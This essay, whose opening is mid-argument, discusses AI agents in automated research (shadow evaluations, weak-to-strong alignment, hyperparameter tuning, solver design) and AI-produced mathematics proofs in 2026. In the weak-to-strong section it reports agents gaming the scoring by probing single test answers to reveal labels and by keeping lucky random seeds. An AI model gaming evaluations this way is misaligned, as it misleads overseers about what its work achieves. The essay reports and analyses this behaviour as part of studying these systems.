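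Both agents started well, with hypotheses close to the authors' early ideas. They then tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals were inadequate for the task. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

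The agents could also ask for reviews of their drafts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, a reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds:

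- poor judgement of what counts as publishable research
- uncreative responses to flaws in the research design
- failure to back out of dead ends
- little sense of the time and money available
- gradual neglect of the instructions, such as the page limit

The agents handled the engineering much better. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

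Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, his newsletter on AI research, reads the result as a sign that today's systems lack "valuable, intuitive creativity". The logs support a somewhat different reading, because the agents had reasonable ideas at the start but gave up on them after weak tests. The agents in the Kaggle competitions also found unusual approaches but had trouble telling which deserved more work. Kirgis's co-authors disagree about whether to call the problem a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting stuck on one line of thought.

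Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also weren't given the option to report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative conclusion. When the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, most of the same failures appeared, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Developers have since released stronger models than either of these. The experiment shows convincingly that these agents failed on these questions, but we can't estimate from it how often current agents would fail.

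### Training a strong model with a weaker one

Agents have done far better on research problems where results can be scored with a number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To simulate this, researchers train a strong model on data labeled by a small, weak model that makes mistakes. They try to get the strong model to perform nearly as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

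The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let *w* be the accuracy of the weak model, *c* the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels, and *s* its accuracy when only the weak model supervises it. Then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

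Those two PGR values are the actual results for people and agents on a task in which the models predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to devise new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by changing the answer to a single test question and seeing whether the score rose, which reveals the correct answer. Agents also tried many random starting points and kept those that happened to score well. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high. But the best method also worked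 on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used while developing it, so at least some of the gain was real. A second method worked on the mathematics data but failed on the programming data.

Wen and colleagues call some of the agents' ideas "alien". One of these, Overlap Density, reached a PGR of 0.75. It scores a training example higher if its label matches those of its neighbours in the strong model's internal representations, and if the weak model is moderately uncertain about it. The strong model is then trained on the higher-scoring half. People might not have thought of this combination, but its components, such as comparing an example with its nearest neighbours, are standard. The other methods that the team describes in detail are also recombinations.

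The nine agents did considerably better when the researchers gave each a different, deliberately vague starting direction than when the agents chose their own. They improved faster and finished higher. Agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers. Detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance gave much worse results than the vague directions, partly because these ideas also clustered around a few approaches. The benefit may have come less from the quality of the human suggestions than from having the agents try different approaches.

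The team then tried one of the stronger methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The method uses the strong model's untrained preferences to spot labels likely to be wrong, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too crude. But they also write that agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models the agents worked with.

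### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy), lying under pressure, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, invented training methods for small models and tested each method with about half an hour of training.

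The score again measures how much of a gap a method closes, here the one between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on them. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores ∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 0) = 0, so an agent can't succeed by doing well only on the easy ones. A method also fails if it makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

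For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The people could not test and repair their ideas, though, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, but a promising first draft can easily fail such a strict rule. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison either. It is better evidence for the value of making and scoring many attempts than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

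Most of these methods were refinements. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. For power seeking, 95% used a standard family of techniques that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But a language model that scored novelty rated the agents' winning methods slightly above the human ideas, at 39 versus 36 for sycophancy and 42 versus 41 for power seeking.

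The team then let agents test only methods the judge rated as sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose to 64 and 66, and they did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the new method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents' earlier ideas were thus conventional partly out of habit, which a change in the loop could break, but a method with a high novelty rating is still far from a new principle.

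In this study, thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. This is hard to reconcile with the weak-to-strong experiment, which Clark takes as a sign that people have to point agents towards creative directions. The results may differ because Chen's agents used a newer model, or because they began with a literature survey, which may have provided the variety that human directions had provided before. In a single run without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap for sycophancy, compared with 29.4% with it.

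The methods also transferred better than Wen's had, working on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, this early version scored 65% in the simulated conversations, close to the released model's 72%. The agent worked on the large model from the start, so it didn't have to transfer a method from a small one. The trial covered only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

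### Inventing a method or finding a better setting

A high score can come from a new method or from a better value for an old setting, and in two cases researchers checked which of these the agent had found. The first is autoresearch, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains it for five minutes, looks at the score and tries something else. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

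Critics replied that AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems, had done this for years. Karpathy answered that earlier methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. If he is right, the agent should be able to find improvements that tuning cannot.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM agents with conventional algorithms on Karpathy's task. The algorithms could adjust 14 settings, such as the network's depth and the learning rates, while the agents could freely rewrite the training code. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

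| Method | Average best score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | about 0.991 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6, free to edit the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a conventional tuning algorithm | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 proposing 30% of the trials | 0.9739 |

The agent could change anything in the code, yet it did about as well as TPE, an algorithm that could change only 14 settings. The difference between them is far smaller than the variation between runs. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents offer little beyond classical tools if they only adjust numbers within a fixed design. The best result came from combining the model with CMA-ES, a classical algorithm, since the model can draw on what usually works in training and CMA-ES keeps better track of what has worked so far. These results don't rule out new methods in longer runs,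 because an idea that improves results only after hours of training would look bad after five minutes.

The second check is more recent and uses newer models, among them GPT-6 Astra. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, asked agents to write solvers, programs that search for good solutions to planning problems. In one condition the agents improved a solver written by experts, and in the other they started with nothing but the problem description and some examples. These are the average results on new cases, with lower numbers better throughout:

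| Problem | Human solver | Improved by agents | Written from scratch by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs on a line of machines (distance from reference values) | 2.05% | 0.45% to 1.08% | −0.46% to −0.22% |
| Shortest round trip through many cities (distance from best known) | 2.24% | 0.014% to 0.073% | 0.40% to 2.20% |
| Cutting glass (waste) | 5.34% | 5.19% to 5.32% | 18.7% to 27.4% |
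| Loading trucks (distance from best contest entries) | 0.42% | −0.29% to 0.27% | 21.7% to 63.4% |

A fifth problem, planning maintenance on a power grid, gave mixed results.

On the round-trip problem, agents improved EAX, a human-written solver that keeps a population of routes and combines pairs of them into better ones. They cut its average excess length from 2.24% to as little as 0.014367%, but none of them changed how it combines routes, so even their best version was a refinement. Lv and colleagues got a slightly lower figure, 0.014315%, by changing only the original solver's population size, from 300 routes to 100.

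On the smaller maps used for development, the agents' versions had beaten the solver with 100 routes, so their extra changes helped there. The advantage disappeared on larger maps, where GPT-6 Astra's version fell from first among the four agents to last.

In scheduling, by contrast, the agents changed how the search itself worked. One version varied how many jobs it removed and reinserted at each step, and sometimes accepted a worse schedule for a while. Both techniques were already known, so the result is a recombination. The solvers that agents wrote from scratch did even better, often beating the best values known to the benchmark. All three models tested both ways produced a better solver from scratch than when they began with the human one. Starting from a mediocre program may have kept the agents near a local optimum. However, Lv and colleagues compared the agents' solvers with fairly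 basic human ones, and better human solvers may exist.

### Why a clear score matters and where it is not enough

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the base model can't explain why agents succeeded on the ten alignment failures and failed in the shadow evaluations. In the first study, each attempt received a numerical score, and the agents could build on the best of some 150 attempts. In the second, the reviewing agent repeatedly rejected drafts with lists of major and minor objections, and the agents mostly addressed the minor ones. The results above largely support Karpathy's claim that agents can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

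The two studies also differ in how long their experiments took. One trained a small model for half an hour, so a failed idea wasted little computing time, while one of the persona agent's last experiments took nine hours on three graphics chips. A conference paper also has to contain something new, while a method for reducing sycophancy only has to work. Two shadow evaluations are too few to show how much of the failure was due to the missing score.

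A score is not enough, though. Glass cutting has an exact one, and agents starting from scratch still wasted more than three times as much glass as the champion's program. In *When AI Designs AI*, the agents received a score for every submission but fell short of the human record in 62 of 72 combinations. They had only ten submissions each, which suggests the number of attempts matters too. Good starting material helped in the harder planning problems, where agents could improve an expert's solver but could not rebuild the years of knowledge it contained.

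The score also has to measure the right thing. When Chen's agents optimised a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise, and Wen's agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Without any score, errors can be harder to notice. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), many alignment research tasks are hard for people to judge, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic mistakes that nobody catches. The graders in the shadow evaluations caught the agents' mistakes, but they had spent months on the same questions.

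None of these studies documents a radical discovery. As on *SkillsBench*, agents could often score well with familiar techniques, so they had little reason to look for anything radical. The unscored questions gave agents more freedom to try new ideas, but the agents abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses within hours. Open problems in mathematics are a better test, because a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct even when every familiar technique has failed.

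## Whether AI's results in mathematics and computer science are leaps

In 2026 AI models passed that test much sooner than most mathematicians had expected. They settled hundreds of open problems, including the most famous one in mathematics. We need to know which ideas the proofs used before we can say whether these results were leaps. Drawing any conclusions from them about self-written skills also requires knowing how the models found them.

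### What the models proved

In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the disproof took only "a straightforward query to a chatbot". The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

Ten more results followed on 1 August, in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. There had been no progress on the main questions behind them for at least a decade. One question concerns a party where a line in one of *k* colours joins every two guests. With two colours and six guests, there are always three guests joined by lines of the same colour. More colours require more guests, and Erdős had asked how fast the number grows. The model proved that it grows faster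 than *c*ᵏ for any fixed *c*. Other results disproved a conjecture of Alain Connes about groups and showed that a lattice problem related to post-quantum cryptography is hard to solve even approximately.

OpenAI published papers on 372 further problems on 6 October. On 26 October it added a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves focus.

The Riemann hypothesis fell on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models.

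### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime, so the count of primes up to *x* is close to

Li(*x*) = ∫₂ˣ d*t* / ln *t*.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error in this estimate to the function

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. Each place where the extended function equals zero adds an error to the estimate. If the real part of the zero is *β*, that error grows roughly like *x* to the power *β*. The zeros that matter all have real parts between 0 and 1, and they lie symmetrically around 1/2. Riemann's hypothesis puts every one of them exactly at 1/2, which makes the error as small as it can be.

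For more than 160 years, nobody could rule out zeros in even a thin vertical strip of fixed width. Mathematicians could exclude them only from a region at the edge that narrows further up. One of the October papers proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none has one below 1/8. This is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Leaving out smaller factors, the new result limits the error in estimating that count to about 10²¹, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

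*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 199-page proof contains a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of small primes. But its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible.

Specialists have studied this proof more closely than most. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new concepts, but this one needed only old concepts and the hidden connections between them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He was well placed to judge because the proof relies partly on techniques he pioneered with Maksym Radziwiłł.

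By the definitions used so far, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was proved by recombination, which is evidence that recombination can go far. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the hypothesis a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Experts had wrongly taken the problem's difficulty as a sign that it needed a new concept. They could also be wrong about other famous problems, so solving one of those wouldn't by itself prove that the solution contained a radical idea.

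### Waves, needles and a failed assumption

The local smoothing conjecture is a better candidate for a new idea. Waves from many directions can meet at one point and be very strong there for an instant. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that such focusing can't last, so at a typical moment the waves are much more spread out than when they are most focused. His conjecture has consequences for the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Parts of a wave travel along lines, like thin beams. If needles pointing in many directions could overlap almost completely, so could beams, and the wave would stay concentrated for longer than Sogge's conjecture allows.

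People had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing, and with it the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes a newly constructed auxiliary equation as the key to the proof. Mathematicians add an auxiliary equation to the original problem when its solutions are easier to control and can tell them something about the solutions they care about.

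Introducing auxiliary equations is an old tactic in this field, so with this step the model may just have found a good instance of it. But nobody had this equation before, and if it also explains other kinds of wave, it may come to look like a new concept. It is too early to say which. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

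The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis was that checking whether a list of logical conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables can all hold takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. Yang reports that hundreds of papers had assumed it to show that other problems are hard. By Schapiro, Black and Varshney's measure, which counts how many other rules depend on a rule, giving up this hypothesis is a large change. But the measure applies to the assumption, not the method used to disprove it, and a result may have radical effects even if its method is ordinary.

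Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, another of the October results, is hard to classify for a similar reason. The problem is whether some algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The obvious way to extend that result was to use equations to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody managed to do so. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof avoids this step. The Transformer's designers similarly dropped a mechanism that earlier networks had relied on. However, mathematicians had already discussed ways to avoid the step, so the model may have completed a known approach.

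### A proof that nobody has read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't yet be classified as a leap or a refinement. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accept the proof. There is no version that people can read. Romero (2026) writes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may contain a new concept, an enormous number of known techniques, or an extension of the ideas behind the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

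In Yates (2026), *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's famous move. Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, is more cautious about the kind of achievement it is. In Persiflage (2026), *Initial Thoughts on RH*, he borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library containing every possible book. He writes that Alpöge found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf, and that mathematicians can now start reading. Calegari later agreed with a reader that this wording gave Alpöge too passive a role, and added that he doesn't know how to judge the achievement.

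Almost all of the library's books are nonsense, so nobody could find 17 million correct lines by picking at random. Something had to guide the search at nearly every step, whether or not the guiding ideas were new.

### What specialists mean by a creative proof

Specialists often praise a proof as creative while recognising its parts. Roman Sauer, who works in geometry and group theory, has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that this trick and two papers based on it appear in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. The model applied a human idea to problems where its inventor hadn't thought of using it.

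The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further, referring in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) to "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". But a clever new idea in a proof is usually smaller than a new principle, perhaps a way to make one estimate work where it had failed before. Most good human papers contain new ideas of that kind too. Alex Kontorovich says that a person who had done this would deserve "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). He is judging the importance of the work, and the medal has often gone to people who joined known tools in unexpected ways.

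It can also be difficult to tell how much of a solution already existed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, draw on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao to describe a spectrum on which a given solution can be hard to place. At one end, the model repeats a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in a way that amounts to research. The published judgements put most of the 2026 results near the research end, but none of these judgements clearly identifies a new concept comparable to Einstein's view of time.

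### Counting open problems

Individual examples can mislead because people remember the spectacular ones. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tried to measure the overall trend by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

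The analysis also tested a common explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in the October release, at 78 of the 372 results, or 21%. One AI-assisted counterexample came in July, when Alpöge used Claude to find an explicit one to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. If most of the results had been counterexamples, fast search could have explained much of the wave, because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying a great many cases, while a general proof has to cover every case.

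These figures are good evidence that AI's success isn't confined to one easy type of result, but they don't measure originality, because a general proof can be routine and a counterexample can require a completely new construction. Problems that are mentioned often are well known and tend to have a large literature of partial results, which gives a model more to recombine. An obscure problem that needs a new concept would hardly affect the count. *Q* (2026), an analysis of how much AI has accelerated discovery, likewise treats the rate of solving problems from existing lists as a crude measure of progress in mathematics.

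### People had posed the problems

One objection is that people posed the problems the models solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest successes in mathematics as of August had come on problems that Paul Erdős posed. The mathematician Nicholas Williams points out in *Proofs and Prompts* that his colleagues also have to work out "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Henry Wilton writes there that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, and that their value comes from mathematicians.

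This is again Battleday and Gershman's hard problem of science, which the 2026 results hardly address. A posed problem comes with both a precise statement and somebody's judgement that it is worth the effort.

The objection doesn't settle whether the solutions were leaps. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem but didn't pose it. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer developed ideal numbers, which became a basic concept of algebra, while working on questions other people had asked. If a new concept counts as a radical discovery when a person finds it while working on someone else's question, it should count when a model does the same. So the objection limits the kind of discovery AI has shown, and people who say radical discovery remains limited to humans would have to mean mainly the discovery of questions.

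### A proof checker is an unusually clear verifier

Another objection is that mathematics suits AI because a program can check whether a proof is right. Most research has no such check, and agents did badly in the shadow evaluations, which had no score.

The checker seems to have helped less in finding the proofs than this suggests. OpenAI writes that its model produced the arguments for the ten advances first and turned them into Lean afterwards. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so the checker apparently didn't lead the model to most of them. A checker clearly does help people trust a result, since OpenAI has withdrawn three of the October papers and repaired 14.

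A proof checker would also be a poor guide for hill climbing. It accepts a finished proof and rejects everything else, so a promising half-proof scores no better than nonsense. In a row of scores like the seven used earlier, nearly every position would have a 0 and one would have a 1, so a climber would have no slope to follow. Splitting a proof into smaller statements and checking each can create a slope, but somebody has to see which statements would be useful, which is much of the difficulty.

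Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark shows that a perfect verifier isn't enough to solve open problems. They gave five models 68 of Erdős's open problems, a fixed harness with Lean, and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Newer models would probably do better. But all five had the same checker, so the failures came from a lack of ideas, or of enough money to look for them.

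The objection is stronger when applied to training. Developers train models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, and a model may learn which lines of argument tend to work. If so, verifiers had shaped its judgement before it saw an open problem, and that judgement may be worse in fields where answers are hard to check. This is a good reason not to expect the same success in a field like sociology, but it doesn't make the mathematical ideas less original.

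### A leap by the model or a leap by its skills

The evidence so far concerns what models can do, while the original argument was about what happens when a model refines its skills. Zhang and colleagues write *M* for a base model and *h* for the harness it runs under, which includes its skills. Suppose *M* finds a new principle. If it does so under a plain harness *h*₀, with no skills from earlier practice, the leap came from the model. If it fails under *h*₀ but succeeds under *h*ₖ, after *k* rounds of refinement, the leap came at least partly from the skills.

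What the developers and the people who worked with them have disclosed points mostly to the first case.

| Result | How the model found it |
|---|---|
| Ten advances, August | An internal version of Astra, using tokens worth about $2,000 for all ten |
| Most of the 372 results, October | One prompt to one agent, with about three hours of computing per result |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October | Outside OpenAI's standard procedure, probably with far more computing |
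| Local smoothing, October | An OpenAI model, which put the proof into Lean the next day |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge working with internal Claude models |

The second row is the most informative. OpenAI says a single prompt to a single agent produced most of the results (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). An agent working this way can keep notes during a run, but it doesn't improve a skill through repeated practice. Leech and colleagues add that three hours of computing rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents OpenAI had used before. In its account of the ten advances, OpenAI likewise credits the model with the arguments and mentions no skills or notes from earlier attempts.

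Mathematicians outside the companies also get results with very little instruction. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to paste in an open problem, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two. Anderson says the encouragement "supposedly" helps and needn't include any coaching, so a skill containing these instructions would be one sentence long.

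OpenAI's model also searched across problems, trying about 4,000 to get its 372 results, a success rate of 9.3%. In *OpenAI, updated*, Persiflage (2026) repeats a rumour that the ten advances took about 500 attempts, which would be a success rate of 2%. Trying many problems makes rare successes much easier to find. If a model had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a new concept for a given problem, 4,000 problems would still yield about four. A typical skill run, by contrast, stays with one kind of task, where there may be no new concept to find.

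The role of skills is least certain in the two Riemann results. OpenAI hasn't said what its special procedure for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was. Calegari thinks Alpöge's success reflects both skill in handling AI systems and access to better models and more computing, but can't say in what proportion. Shared notes and skills could help a great deal with a job as long and repetitive as writing 17 million lines of Lean, but they would then have contributed to the checking and perhaps nothing to the idea.

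These results refute the claim that AI cannot make leaps, if a leap means a connection that specialists had missed for decades. Whether AI has made a leap in the sense of creating a new concept is still undecided. The auxiliary equation for local smoothing is a good candidate, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is mostly unread. The results don't refute the claim that refining skills rarely produces leaps of either kind, because hardly any of this work tested it. But that claim no longer gives much support to the larger conclusion that only people make radical discoveries, since a model that can make leaps without refined skills isn't held back by the limits of those skills.

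Adamczewski and Bloom's set-up could be adapted to test the claim about skills directly. One group of agents would attempt a fixed set of open problems without skills, and another would use skills that the same model had refined on other problems, for the same total cost. If the second group solved more, specialists could compare the extra proofs with the skills to see whether the skills had supplied an idea or only better working habits.

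## How discovery is divided between people and AI

A model that makes a leap without refined skills may still depend on people for the rest of the discovery. Somebody has to choose a problem, frame it as a question with a definite answer, have the idea, carry it out, check the result and explain it to others. Researchers often go back and forth between these stages, and AI has taken over some much more completely than others.

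### Choosing and framing the problem

People still choose nearly all the problems and often do much of the framing. Aaronson (2026) describes an example from his own work in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about long strings of random bits far faster than an ordinary computer. In 2009 they turned this into a question about polynomials. They conjectured that if a polynomial of degree *d* has variables that are all 0 or 1, a value that stays between 0 and 1, and constant variance, then at least one variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*), meaning one divided by some fixed power of *d*. They proved that if the conjecture is true, quantum computers have no such advantage on most inputs.

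AI proved the conjecture in November 2026. By then the remaining question was about polynomials, so working on it required no knowledge of quantum computers.

Models do some framing of their own when they choose how to prove a result. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture from the late 1970s holds that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Ketan Mulmuley had built a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, around a version of this question. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that neither proof uses that programme. The models found a more direct route, though people had posed the question.

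### Having the idea

The proofs of 2026 contain ideas that specialists had missed, and at least one of these may be a new concept. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, started reading it the night it was released. In messages published by her husband, Aaronson, she wrote that the proof introduces a strange new code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy. She said it was different from the two codes she compared it with, and called it "some alien craziness". This was her first impression of a paper she found horribly written, and she still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

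Models compare less well with people when nobody tests their ideas first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared the proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. This goes somewhat against the common view that AI mainly lacks a sense of direction, though following a field's current directions is much easier than choosing a new one.

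A radical idea would also score badly on this measure, because it would match nothing people had published. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this with a blinded review, in which experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that no human paper shared. But the experts rated expected success, and many of Copernicus's contemporaries would have rated his idea low too. The human papers also had an advantage, because researchers had already dropped the ideas that failed. OpenAI's October release likewise left out failed attempts, and a random sample of all attempts would have looked far less impressive.

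### Carrying it out

AI has advanced furthest in carrying out an experiment once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test the company gives each new model. The model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while the code still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

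Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52-fold speedup, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't mean that real training runs are 52 times faster. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because the task stayed the same. That task is also ideal for refinement because it has a fixed goal, an exact score and quick results.

Claude has also improved at other kinds of tasks. On the most open-ended coding work at Anthropic, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single obscure setting. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

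### Judging what to do next

Research taste, the ability to judge which problems and ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in, matters at every stage. Anthropic tested a small part of it using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. In 129 of these sessions, the team found a moment when the researcher took a detour. The team showed models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, chose between the model's step and the researcher's. It chose the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview, the best of April 2026, 64% of the time.

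The choice of cases favours the models, because the researcher had made a poor move in every one of them. Anthropic says openly that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that every moment in a session is of one kind or the other, that a fraction *f* are detours, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. The judge would then prefer the model's step in a share of moments equal to

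0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*),

which is above one half only if *f* is more than 0.30/0.44, or 68%. So unless researchers were on a detour about two-thirds of the time, the judge would not usually have preferred the model's step. That doesn't mean the model's steps were usually worse, since a model that proposed the same strong move as the researcher could not have beaten it.

Using Claude as the judge introduces two further possible biases. Claude had evidence that the researcher's path had gone wrong but none about the model's path, which nobody had followed and which may have gone wrong too. It may also rate suggestions higher when they resemble its own. Both biases probably affect old and new models similarly, so the rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone. The rise is still modest for 129 cases, since each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

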